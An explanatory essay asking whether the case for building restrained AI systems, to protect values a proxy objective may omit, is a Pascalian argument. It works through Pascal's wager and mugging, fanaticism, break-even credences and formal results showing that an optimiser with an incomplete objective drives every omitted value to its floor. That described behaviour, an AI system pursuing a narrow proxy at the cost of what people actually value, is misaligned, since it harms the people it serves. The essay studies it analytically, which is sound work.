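# Is It Pascalian to Design AI Around Values That May Be Essential and Left Out?

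## The argument and the charge against it

Anyone who builds an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to give it an aim, and the aim rarely covers everything people care about. A system that pursues an incomplete aim hard enough may use up whatever the aim leaves out. Much of that may hardly matter, but some of it might be something nothing else can make up for, and losing it would mean losing most of the value at stake. Some people conclude that designers should build AI systems to hold back, accepting a smaller gain on the stated aim to protect things the designers may have forgotten. On this view, a moderate suspicion that the aim omits something irreplaceable is enough reason to hold back, because the loss would be so large.

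Critics often call this kind of argument Pascalian, meaning that it seems persuasive only because the possible gain or loss is so large, however unlikely that outcome may be. The name comes from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, who argued that even a small chance of God's existence makes belief the prudent choice. Judging whether the charge fits the case of AI requires defining a few terms, reviewing some history, and setting out the argument step by step.

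### What an objective leaves out

Suppose a student on a tight budget asks a flatmate to buy groceries with as many calories as possible for the money. The flatmate diligently does so and comes home with flour, sugar and oil, but no fruit.

The instruction about calories is a **proxy objective**, a goal given to the shopper, or to an AI system, that covers only part of what people value. Fruit is an **omitted value**, something the student cares about that the instruction does not mention. How bad the omission is depends on what the fruit provided. If the student just liked the taste, the money saved will buy other pleasures, and the value is **replaceable**. If the fruit was the student's only source of vitamin C, the value is **essential**, because no amount of flour prevents scurvy. Someone who had never heard of vitamins could not tell which was true, and would have to shop based on a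 **credence**, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, such as 0.3 that a body cannot do without fruit.

A flatmate who spends all the money on calories is practising **strong optimisation**, which means increasing the proxy objective as much as possible, regardless of the effect on anything else. A more cautious flatmate keeps some of the money for things the student may have forgotten to mention. An AI system with a **restrained design** follows the same principle, giving up some gain on the proxy objective to protect what the objective may have left out.

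Proxies are common outside AI too. Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, lists test scores as a proxy for education and step counts for health. He also imagines a university department that measures its research by counting publications. The count rises at first because people work harder, and later because they publish many variations on the same paper. Neth treats the significance of the papers as an essential value, since he supposes that once it has sunk to its minimum, no increase in their number can compensate.

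*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) gives reasons to doubt that AI designers can avoid omissions by writing better objectives. It compares an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, to a contract. Contracts have gaps because drafters cannot think of every circumstance, because drafting takes effort, and because courts could not verify some terms. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose and expect to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in reward design for each of these, and they regard some misspecification as unavoidable. Their argument is good support for expecting omissions, but it does not show how often the omitted value is essential, like vitamin C, and how often it is dispensable, like the taste of an orange.

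### Pascal's wager, Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

The argument for restraint and the charge against it both use **expected value**. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* calculates an action's expected value by multiplying the value it would have in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state, then adding the results. For example, a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning $50 has an expected value of $5. Under standard decision theory, one should choose the action with the highest expected value.

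Pascal's wager applies this recipe to religious belief. Believers gain an eternity of bliss if God exists, and lose some hours to prayer and a few worldly pleasures if he does not. An infinite prize has infinite expected value at any probability above zero, so it makes no difference how small the chance is, according to *Pascal's Wager* in The Philosophers' Magazine. A reader who thinks God very unlikely therefore still has to accept the practical conclusion.

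The oldest reply is that there are many possible gods. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts this as the first of two major flaws, because several religions promise eternal bliss to their own believers and eternal punishment to everybody else. One can even imagine a god who admits only atheists to heaven. Any action that might earn an infinite reward might then also earn an infinite penalty, so the calculation no longer favours any action.

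That reply depends on the infinities, and in 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, showed in *Pascal's Mugging* that the problem arises without them. He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The number is written with four arrows, in the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for very fast growth. With two arrows, 3^^3 is already 7,625,597,484,987. With three, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

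The number 3^^^^3 is finite and takes only a few symbols to write down. Yudkowsky was thinking about formal versions of Occam's razor, in which a hypothesis loses probability with each extra bit of information needed to describe it. A threat can therefore grow in size much faster than it shrinks in probability. Even if the stranger is very unlikely to be telling the truth, multiplying that small probability by 3^^^^3 gives an expected harm that far outweighs five dollars. Yudkowsky raised this as a problem about machines. A person would dismiss the mugger, but tiny differences between tiny probabilities would determine the choices of an AI system that acted only on such calculations. He wrote that he had no satisfactory solution.

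Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the case into a dialogue with exact figures. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay him back many times over. Pascal sensibly resists at first, because his credence falls as the promise grows. He might give one chance in a thousand to a repayment of ten times the wallet's contents, but he thinks a repayment of 20,000 livres is much less likely. The mugger then stops offering money and claims to be a magician from the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the man will keep his word, at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives an expected gain of 100 days. The wallet is worth only one happy day to Pascal, so he hands it over.

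Bostrom's Pascal is easy to exploit because he maximises expected value and his measure of value has no upper limit, so that twice as many happy days are always twice as good. Together, these commitments lead towards **fanaticism**, the view that any probability, however tiny, of a good (or bad) enough outcome can outweigh a certain modest one. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of work on the subject gives the example of a charity whose project is probably physically impossible, but whose success would be so valuable that its expected value is very high. A fanatic prefers it to a charity with a dependable result. Most people find this absurd, but some philosophers accept it. Hayden Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that the ways of avoiding fanaticism have severe problems of their own.

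### The argument in five steps

With these terms in place, the case for restraint runs as follows.

1. There is a moderate credence, well short of certainty, that the proxy objective leaves out an essential value.
2. If it does, strong optimisation will destroy nearly all of the value at stake.
3. If the omitted value is replaceable, strong optimisation costs little.
4. So nearly all of the expected loss from strong optimisation comes from the possibility that the omitted value is essential.
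5. So that possibility should govern the design of AI systems, and designers should choose restraint.

None of the writers discussed here states all five steps of the argument. It is a reconstruction from claims they made for different purposes and with different degrees of confidence.

The idea that losing a single value could ruin everything comes from another of Yudkowsky's essays, *Value is Fragile* (2009). He asks readers to imagine a mind that has almost all human values and lacks only boredom, our wish not to repeat the same thing endlessly. It settles on one superb experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. He then imagines a mind that wants to feel it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but does not care whether it has. He also describes the reverse, a machine that makes real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though he says he does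 not know whether this is possible. He considers all these futures close to worthless. "A single blow and all value shatters," he writes, though he adds that not every omission would have this effect, only that more than one would.

These thought experiments persuade only readers who share Yudkowsky's reaction to them. He says that the full defence of his thesis draws on three quarters of what he had written on the blog by then, and he does not try to repeat it. A philosopher who holds that pleasure is the only good could judge the mind replaying its one superb experience to be an excellent outcome, and conclude that boredom was never essential. So the essay gives a reason to take essential values seriously, but it falls far short of showing that boredom, or any other particular value, is one of them.

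Yudkowsky is much more confident than the argument requires. He thinks a future detached from human values would very probably be dull and pointless. Anyone who shares that confidence need not worry about Pascal, since a near-certain catastrophe is not a long shot. Step 1 uses a moderate credence to accommodate people who find his examples only suggestive. This exposes the argument to the charge of being Pascalian, because once the credence is below certainty, one can ask how low it may go.

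An AI system may wreck something people value merely because nobody mentioned it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains why in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). A system that optimises only some of the variables in a problem will often push the others to extreme values, and if people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. He compares this with the old stories of the genie in the lamp and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Russell does not claim that the extreme values or the bad result are certain.

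Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled this idea mathematically, in a world with limited resources, and proved that a system that reaches the best state for its proxy objective drives every unmentioned attribute to its minimum. They illustrate the model with a service that recommends videos or posts. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the community's well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the proxy objective contains only revenue and engagement. During optimisation, the designer's true utility rises, levels off and then drops, because the system keeps moving resources away from diversity and well-being.

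That model contains no probabilities. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the designer values all four attributes and work out what follows. They do not ask what to do when one is unsure whether a missing attribute is essential. Their work is therefore about what happens after an omission, and it cannot supply the credence in step 1.

These writers give too little attention to the claim that losing replaceable values does little harm, which is not safe to assume in general. In one of Neth's examples, a world's value is the sum of two features, happiness and beauty, so a unit of one fully makes up for a unit of the other. The proxy objective includes only happiness, and the system sacrifices all the beauty. If the world starts with 2 units of each, its total value rises from 4 to about 4.25, so leaving beauty out does no harm compared with doing nothing. If it starts with 3 units of each,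 its value falls from 6 to the same 4.25, a loss of nearly a third, even though neither feature is essential. That loss is still partial, and the argument depends on the contrast between a partial loss and losing nearly everything. Step 3 is best read as the claim that losing replaceable values does much less harm than losing essential ones.

### What the critics object to

A critic will think of the mugger at steps 4 and 5. Out of all the hypotheses about what people value, the argument bases the design on the hypothesis that something essential is missing, because so much would be lost if it were true. The critic says that if the stakes are large enough, the probability of that hypothesis no longer affects the decision. The recommendation would then stay the same even if researchers studied human values for ten years and concluded that essential values are much rarer than they had thought.

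The comparison with Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging also suggests a second objection, which parallels the many-gods objection to the wager. If possible essential values deserve this much weight, so do possible essential values that count against restraint. Restraint might itself sacrifice something irreplaceable, such as lives that a less restrained system would have saved in time, and a critic can give that hypothesis moderate credence too. Supporters of restraint then have to explain why their neglected value matters more than the critic's. They can't do this by appealing to how terrible the loss would be, because the critic can make the same appeal.

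In *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), Yudkowsky complains that people are too quick to invoke Pascal when they hear of a large payoff. His example is cryonics, which means freezing people at death in the hope that later technology will revive them. When people hear that success might bring a thousand extra years of life, they reply that this is Pascal's wager. They infer that the argument would work even if the chance were tiny, and then slip into assuming that the chance *is* tiny. Yudkowsky thinks Pascal's reasoning fails because the probability is minute and there are equally large payoffs on the opposite side, not because the prize is big. If he is right, settling the charge against the argument for restraint requires numerical estimates, and it isn't enough to observe that a great deal is at stake.

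### An example with numbers

Suppose a system's proxy objective leaves out one thing that people care about, and its designers can choose either strong optimisation or a restrained design. Let 1 stand for the best available result and 0 for a world that has lost nearly everything worth having.

| | Omitted value is replaceable | Omitted value is essential |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimisation | 1 | 0 |
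| Restrained design | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Restraint reduces the possible gain by a fifth but makes the outcome the same in both columns. The figures are only illustrative, and they overstate how safe restraint is, because a real restrained system might fail to protect a value that its designers never identified.

If *p* is the credence that the omitted value is essential, the expected value of strong optimisation is (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p*. The expected value of the restrained design is 0.8 whatever *p* is. The two are equal when *p* = 0.2. This is the **break-even credence**, at which the designers have no reason, on expected value, to prefer either design.

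At a credence of 0.3, strong optimisation has an expected value of 0.7, which is less than restraint's 0.8. At a credence of 0.01, strong optimisation has an expected value of 0.99 and is the better choice. So if evidence lowers a designer's credence from 0.3 to 0.01, the decision changes, which the critic said could not happen.

The same figures show a gap in the argument. Strong optimisation falls short of the best result, 1, only when the omitted value is essential, so all of its expected loss comes from that case. This holds whether the credence in an essential omission is 0.01 or 0.3, and step 4 is therefore true at both. But at 0.01 the expected loss is only 0.01, while restraint loses 0.2 for certain. Step 5 therefore does not follow from step 4 alone. The argument also needs the premise that the credence is above the break-even point, which depends on how much restraint loses. If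 the restrained design yielded 0.95 instead of 0.8, the break-even credence would drop to 0.05.

Besides expected value, the designs can be compared by **stochastic dominance**. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and, for at least one level, more likely.

The example is tame because the 0 in the table limits the loss. Suppose someone objects that losing an essential value is far worse than that, and replaces the 0 with −19, while restraint still gives up only 0.2. The expected value of strong optimisation becomes (1 − *p*) − 19*p*, or 1 − 20*p*, and the break-even credence falls from 0.2 to 0.01. With −199 in the table, it falls to 0.001. If nothing limits how bad the entry may be, then for any credence above zero, including the one in 10 quadrillion that Bostrom's Pascal gave his mugger, some entry is low enough to make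 restraint the better choice.

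## What it means to call an argument Pascalian

People who call an argument Pascalian may be making either of two charges. The **long-shot charge** is that the outcome behind the decision is wildly unlikely. The **insensitivity charge** is that the conclusion would stand however unlikely that outcome became.

The two charges are easy to confuse because both apply to the mugger's argument. His story is absurd, and he can always raise his offer to make up for any further doubt. But an argument can be open to the insensitivity charge even when the probability in it is 30% or 50%, as Pascal's own argument was.

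### Pascal's coin toss

The passage known as Pascal's wager contains several arguments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses separately. In one, Pascal gives God's existence a probability of 1/2, like a coin toss, and measures the stake and the prize in lives. Staking one life to win two is a fair bet, which one may take or leave, but Pascal thinks it would be imprudent to refuse if the prize is three lives.

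So far the probability matters. Someone who put the chance at a quarter would be right to turn down the three lives, because a quarter of three is less than the one life at stake. The bet is fair at a chance of 1/2 for a prize of two lives, 1/3 for three and 1/1,000 for a thousand. Then Pascal makes the prize an eternity of happiness, and any chance above zero makes the bet worth taking. According to the encyclopedia, he realises here that the figure of 1/2 "plays no real role in the argument", and he moves on to the version that now bears his name.

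The philosopher Ian Hacking called the probability of 1/2 "a monstrous premiss", and many of Pascal's readers would not have accepted it. Still, an even chance is not a small one. If the reasoning goes wrong here, it is because the probability no longer affects the conclusion.

### How the loss sets the threshold

The same thing can happen to the designers choosing between strong optimisation and a restrained design. Keep the figures from the earlier table, but let the result of strong optimisation be −*L* instead of 0 when the omitted value is essential, so that *L* measures how far below zero the loss goes. With credence *p* that the value is essential, strong optimisation has an expected value of

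(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−*L*) = 1 − *p*(1 + *L*).

This equals restraint's 0.8 when *p*(1 + *L*) = 0.2, so the break-even credence is

*p* = 0.2 / (1 + *L*).

The 0.2 is the value given up if restraint turns out to have been unnecessary, and 1 + *L* is the difference between the best and worst results. The table gives the break-even credence for four sizes of loss. Its last column shows the factor by which a 30% credence would have to shrink before the advice changed.

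| Loss below zero (*L*) | Break-even credence | How far 30% can shrink |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.5 times |
| 9 | 2% | 15 times |
| 999 | 1 in 5,000 | 1,500 times |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 5 million | about 1.5 million times |

Imagine two design teams that both hold a credence of 30%. One takes *L* to be 0 and the other takes it to be a million, and both choose restraint. If ten years of research then lowers the credence to 1%, the team with *L* = 0 should switch to strong optimisation, as in the earlier example. The other team should stay with restraint, and would do so even if the credence had fallen to one in a million. That team didn't need to do the research, because no result it was at all likely to get would have changed its decision.

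Neither team is acting on a small probability, since 30% is slightly less than the chance of rolling a five or a six on a die. But the insensitivity charge is fairly strong against the team with the enormous *L* and very weak against the other.

What a team would have recommended at a credence of one in a million matters even if its credence really is 30%. Restraint may well be right at 30%, but a team that would have recommended it at practically any credence can't offer the recommendation as a response to the evidence. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 37°C gives the right reading for a healthy patient, but a nurse who knows it is stuck learns nothing from it.

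### Fanaticism defined

Philosophers have a formal version of the insensitivity charge in the definition of fanaticism. Wilkinson compares a safe option, which yields a modest value *v* for certain, with a risky one, which yields a larger value *V* with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Fanaticism is then the following claim:

> For any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, some finite *V* is large enough to make the risky option better than the safe one.

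In his version of the choice between two charities, $2,000 spent on bednets will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The same sum spent on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives. The research has the higher expected value even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and would still have it if the bednets saved a billion people.

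The 0 in the definition only marks a point on a scale. Wilkinson points out that an outcome labelled 0 may contain enormous numbers of happy lives, as long as the differences between the outcomes are in the right proportions. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, illustrates this with a choice between Utopia and Mega Utopia. However good Utopia is, a fanatic would give up the certainty of it for a tiny chance of a sufficiently better Mega Utopia.

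The designers are worried about a loss, so a version of the definition about losses fits them better. Jeffrey Sanford Russell calls this version Negative Fanaticism in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021). It holds that for any finite loss *x* and any probability *p* above zero, there is some finite loss *y* so bad that it is better to suffer *x* for certain than to run a risk *p* of *y*. In the example, *x* is 0.2, the loss from restraint, and *y* is 1 + *L*. If the designers maximise expected value and *L* has no upper limit, they satisfy the definition, because restraint is the better choice whenever *L* is above 0.2/*p* − 1. For a credence of one in 10 quadrillion, an *L* of a little over 2 quadrillion is enough.

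Both definitions start with a probability and then require a gain or loss large enough to outweigh it, so the size of the gain or loss can depend on the probability. Neither requires a single finite loss that outweighs every probability. Only an infinite loss could do that, and Russell reserves "properly Pascalian" for wagers with infinite values at stake. A team that fixes *L* at 1,000,000 is therefore not, strictly speaking, immune to evidence, because its advice would change once the probability fell somewhere below one in five million.

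A supporter of restraint can lose even that much sensitivity to the credence by letting *L* grow. Suppose a critic brings the credence down from 30% to one in a billion, and the supporter replies that the loss might be far worse than they had assumed. If the supporter would give the same reply at one in a trillion, nothing the critic finds out about the credence can change the conclusion. Bostrom's mugger did this when he kept improving his offer. It is therefore worth asking a supporter of restraint to state and defend a figure for *L* before anyone settles on a credence.

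Russell separates fanaticism into an idea about value, that some things are extremely good or bad, and an idea about risk, that an absurdly small chance of such a thing can justify a large sacrifice. Someone can avoid fanaticism by rejecting either idea, holding that value has a limit or that very small chances deserve less weight than they get in an expected value calculation. The formula for the break-even credence assumes the idea about risk but leaves the idea about value open, because it doesn't specify how large *L* can be.

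### A robot with two moralities

The insensitivity charge also comes up in work on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when unsure which ethical theory is right. There the small probability is one's credence in a theory rather than the chance of an event.

A leading proposal for choosing under moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Each option has a choiceworthiness rating under each ethical theory. One multiplies each rating by one's credence in that theory, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. This is an expected-value calculation with ethical theories in place of states of the world. Part of its appeal is that every theory counts, weighted by one's credence in it.

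Szabo, Criado and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, argue that fanaticism undermines this appeal, since a theory in which one has little confidence can determine the decision. They treat the theories rather like members of a society whose preferences have to be combined, and define fanaticism as a property of the rule for combining them.

Suppose, for example, that a rescue robot has a credence of 0.99 in one ethical theory and 0.01 in another, and the theories disagree about which of two ways to carry out a rescue is better. Under the favoured theory, the first way is better by 1 unit, which counts for 0.99 when weighted by the robot's credence. If the second way is better by 50 units under the other theory, that counts for 0.5, and the robot chooses the first. Above 99 units, it chooses the second. At 1,000 units, the second way's advantage counts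 for 10, and the robot follows a theory that it considers 99% likely to be wrong.

Making the credence smaller doesn't prevent this. At a credence of 0.0001, the switch comes at 9,999 units. In general, for a theory with credence *c*, it comes when the theory's preference is (1 − *c*)/*c* times as strong as the combined preference of its rivals, which is finite for any *c* above zero. So if nothing limits how strong a theory's preferences can be, a theory with any credence above zero can determine which option maximises expected choiceworthiness. Szabo and colleagues propose non-fanatical rules based on trimmed means and medians.

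The designers of the AI system are in much the same position as the robot. On one account of value the omitted thing is replaceable, and strong optimisation is better by 0.2. On the other it is essential, and restraint is better by 0.8 + *L*. If the designers give the second account a credence of 0.01, it needs a preference 99 times as strong as the first one's, which means that 0.8 + *L* must exceed 19.8 and *L* must exceed 19. The formula for the break-even credence gives the same answer. (Both calculations assume that the two accounts measure value in the same units, which is a large assumption.)

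The complaint is more serious when the credence is smaller. Few people would mind much if an account of value with a credence of 30% sometimes prevailed over one with 70%, particularly when far more was at stake according to the first. Critics object to a rule under which an account with a credence of one in a trillion could still prevail if its stakes were high enough. Maximising expected choiceworthiness is such a rule, even when the credences used in a particular case are moderate.

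### Do high stakes mean low odds?

Defenders of high-stakes arguments usually reply to the long-shot charge, and they have a good case. The critics Yudkowsky describes in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* start from the insensitivity charge and mistake it for the long-shot charge. That inference is invalid, because how much someone stands to gain from cryonics is not evidence about whether it works.

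He also suggests that critics look instead at how probable a possibility is apart from its payoff. Some possibilities, he says, "get significant chunks of probability mass purely on merit". He thinks cryonics is one of these, because on his view of neuroscience the brain probably stores memories in a form that freezing could preserve. The same standard is fair for essential values. Anyone who claims a credence of 30% should be able to support it without mentioning how terrible the loss would be.

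But this reply doesn't answer the insensitivity charge. Yudkowsky objects to inferring one charge from the other, and he never denies that the argument would work even if the chance were tiny. His own opening example is open to the charge. He had remarked that if our species could have an infinite future, then cutting ourselves off from it would be a mistake that outweighed every finite mistake we ever made. When somebody mentioned Pascal, he answered that an infinite future is not a far-fetched possibility. Physics as we know it rules one out, but another discovery as big as quantum mechanics might change that, and many simple sets of physical laws would allow computation to go on forever. Even if he is right, the loss is still infinite, so the break-even credence is zero, and his careful case for taking the possibility seriously has no effect on the decision, just as Pascal's 1/2 had none.

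In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis defends acting on small probabilities in a different way, by looking at what people already do. He works on risks to human survival and had heard others in the field say that working on a risk of only 1 in 1,000 meant falling for Pascal's wager. Lewis thinks it is a mistake to say this about any risk of one in a million or more. To him, one in 10 billion seems reasonably Pascalian, and one in a hundred definitely does not.

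Lewis's main example is flying. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, which he estimates is between one flight in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Fewer than one flight in a million has an engine failure that leads to a fatal crash. Airlines nevertheless use aircraft that can land on the remaining engine, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every take-off. A pilot who skipped the rehearsal would probably come to no harm, but most of us admire pilots who do rehearse. Lewis also mentions astronomers who watch for asteroids big enough to be planet killers, although the chance of such an impact is only about one in a million to one in 10 million per century.

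These cases count heavily against the long-shot charge. A credence of 30% is 300,000 times Lewis's threshold, and even 1% is 10,000 times that threshold. If sensible people prepare for an engine failure, it can't be a mistake in principle to prepare for something one thinks is 30% likely to be true. This doesn't settle whether the 30% is better than a guess.

The comparison with aviation safety supports restraint less if the credence is very low. Aviation safety costs little relative to what it protects, whereas restraint in the example gives up a fifth of the possible gain. At a credence of one in a million, giving that up would be worthwhile only if *L* were about 200,000 or more. A passenger can be glad that pilots train for engine failure without accepting a trade-off like that.

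Lewis notices that a risk can seem negligible for a single act but be large over many repetitions. By his rough estimate, crossing a road once without looking both ways carries about an 8-in-a-million chance of serious injury, while doing so every day for eighty years carries roughly a one-in-five chance. Our credence that an objective omits an essential value doesn't build up like this when designers give the same objective to many systems. Each crossing adds a separate risk, whereas the omitted value is either essential in all of those systems or in none of them.

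The precautions Lewis describes are also quite sensitive to probability. If engines never failed, nobody would practise for engine failure. He says that if some of these precautions turn out to be unreasonable, it will be because the probability multiplied by the stakes is too small to justify them, which means that different numbers could have changed the verdict. He also allows that something different may be called for at 10⁻⁶⁰. The insensitivity charge is about what an argument would recommend at probabilities that small, so showing that it is reasonable to prepare for engine failure cannot answer it.

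A defender of fanaticism such as Wilkinson could accept the charge and deny that insensitivity is a fault. Supporters of restraint who think it is a fault can avoid it by relying on a smaller loss. At a credence of 30%, restraint has the higher expected value whenever strong optimisation would leave less than a third of the best result in the essential case, since 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.8. A loss of that size is serious but not astronomical, and a supporter with a credence of 30% gains nothing by adding that it might be a million times worse. However, the argument then no longer persuades everybody. To persuade someone whose credence is 1%, the supporter would still need a loss that takes the result far below zero, and would have to give reasons for believing in one.

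## How an omitted value leads to loss, and whether the loss has a limit

Supporters of restraint whose argument relies on a very large loss have to explain where that loss would come from. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a system with an incomplete objective can make the world arbitrarily bad, but they assumed that the world can get that bad, which is what the supporters need to show. Economists faced a similar difficulty when they argued about catastrophic climate change.

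### Why a system uses up what its objective omits

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about, and more of any attribute is better. Raising any attribute uses more resources, and the total used can't exceed a fixed limit. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take, just as the amount of fruit in a grocery basket can't fall below zero. The system has a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world until that objective is as high as it can go within the resource limit.

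Theorem 1 is the result mentioned earlier, that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. The flatmate who shops for calories illustrates the proof. Suppose the flatmate claims to have finished, but the basket still contains an orange. Putting the orange back would free money for more flour, and the basket would then hold more calories, so the flatmate had not finished. In general, whenever an omitted attribute is above its floor, the system can lower it slightly without affecting the proxy objective and use the freed resources on something the objective includes.

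The result holds whatever method the system uses to search for better states, but it depends on the assumption that each attribute uses up resources. If the shop gave away a bag of flour with every orange, a flatmate who cared only about calories would buy oranges. A NeurIPS referee for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper complained that assumptions of this kind were "doing a lot of work" without much discussion.

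We can't tell from Theorem 1 how bad the final state is. In the example of the service that recommends videos or posts, utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the floors are at zero, optimising revenue plus engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1. Diversity and well-being fall to zero, but the service keeps about 70% of the best possible utility.

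### When the loss can be as large as one likes

Theorem 2 goes further, under a condition called compactness. For any level of utility, the set of states that reach at least that level and stay within the resource limit, ignoring the floors, must include its own edges and not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any one direction must lead to a state that either exceeds the resource limit or falls below the chosen level of utility.

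Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if compactness holds at every level, optimising the proxy objective can bring utility down to any level, however low. For example, utility will eventually fall to a terrible level such as −100, or below it, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

The proof resembles the one about the orange. Compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states with a utility of at least −100 has the highest proxy score among them. The system can then lower the omitted attribute a little more, if the floor allows, and use the resources this frees to raise the score. The new state scores higher than every feasible state with a utility of at least −100, so its own utility must be below −100. A system that maximizes its score will therefore also end up below −100.

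In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the size of the loss depends on how low beauty can go. The world's value is *x* + *y*, where *x* is happiness and *y* is beauty, and the budget requires 2^*x* + 2^*y* to be no more than 20. Each extra unit of either uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. A system that maximises happiness alone can never get more than about 4.32 units of it, however much beauty it sacrifices. If beauty can't go below 0, the final value is about 4.25. With a floor of −10, the value is about −5.7, and with a floor of −1,000 it is about −995.7. The system would lower beauty from 0 to −1,000 to gain less than a tenth of a unit of happiness.

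Compactness holds in all three versions, but only low floors lead to disaster. Neth points out that Theorem 2 shows only what would happen if the floors were low, and they might not be. When the world starts with 2 units of each feature and beauty can't fall below 0, maximising happiness even improves the world slightly, which Neth credits to the lower bound.

For this reason, Theorem 2 is poor evidence for an enormous loss. The same referee summarized the paper's main result as saying that the system can do arbitrarily badly if "there is an arbitrarily poor area of the space". The result is still useful because it shows that a system would go there for even a tiny gain on its proxy objective. But a supporter of restraint who claims that the loss could be a million times worse than losing everything still has to argue that such a state exists.

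### How easily one value replaces another

Many omitted values can fall no lower than zero, as when there is no beauty or no friendship. How much value is then left depends on whether other goods can make up for the missing one. Economists use the **elasticity of substitution** to measure how easily one good can replace another. If it is infinite, the goods are interchangeable. If it is 1 or below, nothing can make up for losing all of one good.

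Suppose people care about two values equally and there are two units of resources to share between them. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts that each value receives, and let *s* be the elasticity of substitution. A standard formula for the overall value is

*V* = (½*x*^*r* + ½*y*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*s* − 1)/*s*.

An even split gives each value one unit, and *V* is 1. If the proxy objective mentions only the first value, the system gives it both units, so that *x* = 2 and *y* = 0. For *s* above 1, the formula then simplifies to

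*V* = 2^(−1/(*s* − 1)).

| Elasticity of substitution (*s*) | Value left, compared with an even split |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.1 | 0.001 |
| 1 or below | 0 |

Only the last row describes a strictly essential value, but losing a value with an elasticity of 1.1 is almost as dangerous. With a credence of 30%, supporters of restraint need strong optimisation to leave less than a third of the best result, which happens whenever *s* is below about 1.63. So they only have to persuade people that the omitted value would be hard to replace, not that nothing could make up for it.

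The first row also strengthens their case. The original table of outcomes was based on the assumption that losing a replaceable value does no harm, which is true only if the elasticity is infinite. At an elasticity of 5, strong optimisation yields 0.84 in the replaceable case instead of 1. If restraint still yields 0.8, the break-even credence falls from 20% to about 5%, even though the outcomes in the essential case are unchanged.

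However, *V* falls to zero in the last row only if the system uses up the omitted value completely. Leaving it 1% of the resources would give a *V* of about 0.2 at an elasticity of 1. *V* also never goes below zero, so the formula can't describe a future worse than having nothing of value, such as one full of suffering. Supporters who have such a future in mind need a separate argument for it.

### The same ranking on two scales

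At an elasticity of 1, the formula for *V* becomes √(*xy*). Two designers who both think the omitted value is essential could measure the value of a world differently, one by √(*xy*) and the other by ln *x* + ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The second measure is twice the logarithm of the first, so it rises whenever the first does. The designers therefore agree about which of any two worlds is better, as long as both contain some of each value.

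As *y* shrinks towards zero, the value of the world falls to a minimum of 0 on the first designer's scale, but falls without limit on the second designer's. If the system might use up *y* entirely, the first designer's expected loss is modest when the probability is small, while the second designer's is infinite at any probability above zero.

Both designers think that people need *x* and *y* together, so this belief alone can't make the expected loss infinite. Their expected losses differ because they use different scales for risk. Choices between guaranteed outcomes reveal only which outcome someone prefers, and they would be the same on either scale. To tell the scales apart, one has to ask about gambles, such as how large a chance of losing everything someone would accept in return for a gain of a fifth.

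Suppose that restraint is certain to yield a *V* of 0.8, and that strong optimisation yields 1 if the omitted value is replaceable and much less if it is essential. The next table gives the break-even credence when the designers calculate expected values using *V*, ln *V* and −1/*V*. All three scales rank outcomes in the same order when there is no uncertainty.

| *V* left in the essential case | Using *V* | Using ln *V* | Using −1/*V* |
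|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 9.7% | 2.8% |
| 0.001 | 20% | 3.2% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.000001 | 20% | 1.6% | 1 in 4 million |
| 0 | 20% | zero | zero |

With *V*, the break-even credence hardly changes as the remainder shrinks, because a remainder of 0.001 is nearly as bad as 0. With −1/*V*, it falls roughly in proportion to the remainder. (On that scale, a remainder of 0.001 corresponds to an *L* of about 800 in the earlier formula.) With the logarithm, it falls more slowly than the logarithm's reputation suggests, and the remainder would have to be about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ before the break-even credence reached 0.1%. But if exactly nothing is left, restraint is the better choice on both of the unlimited scales at any credence above zero, which is fanaticism.

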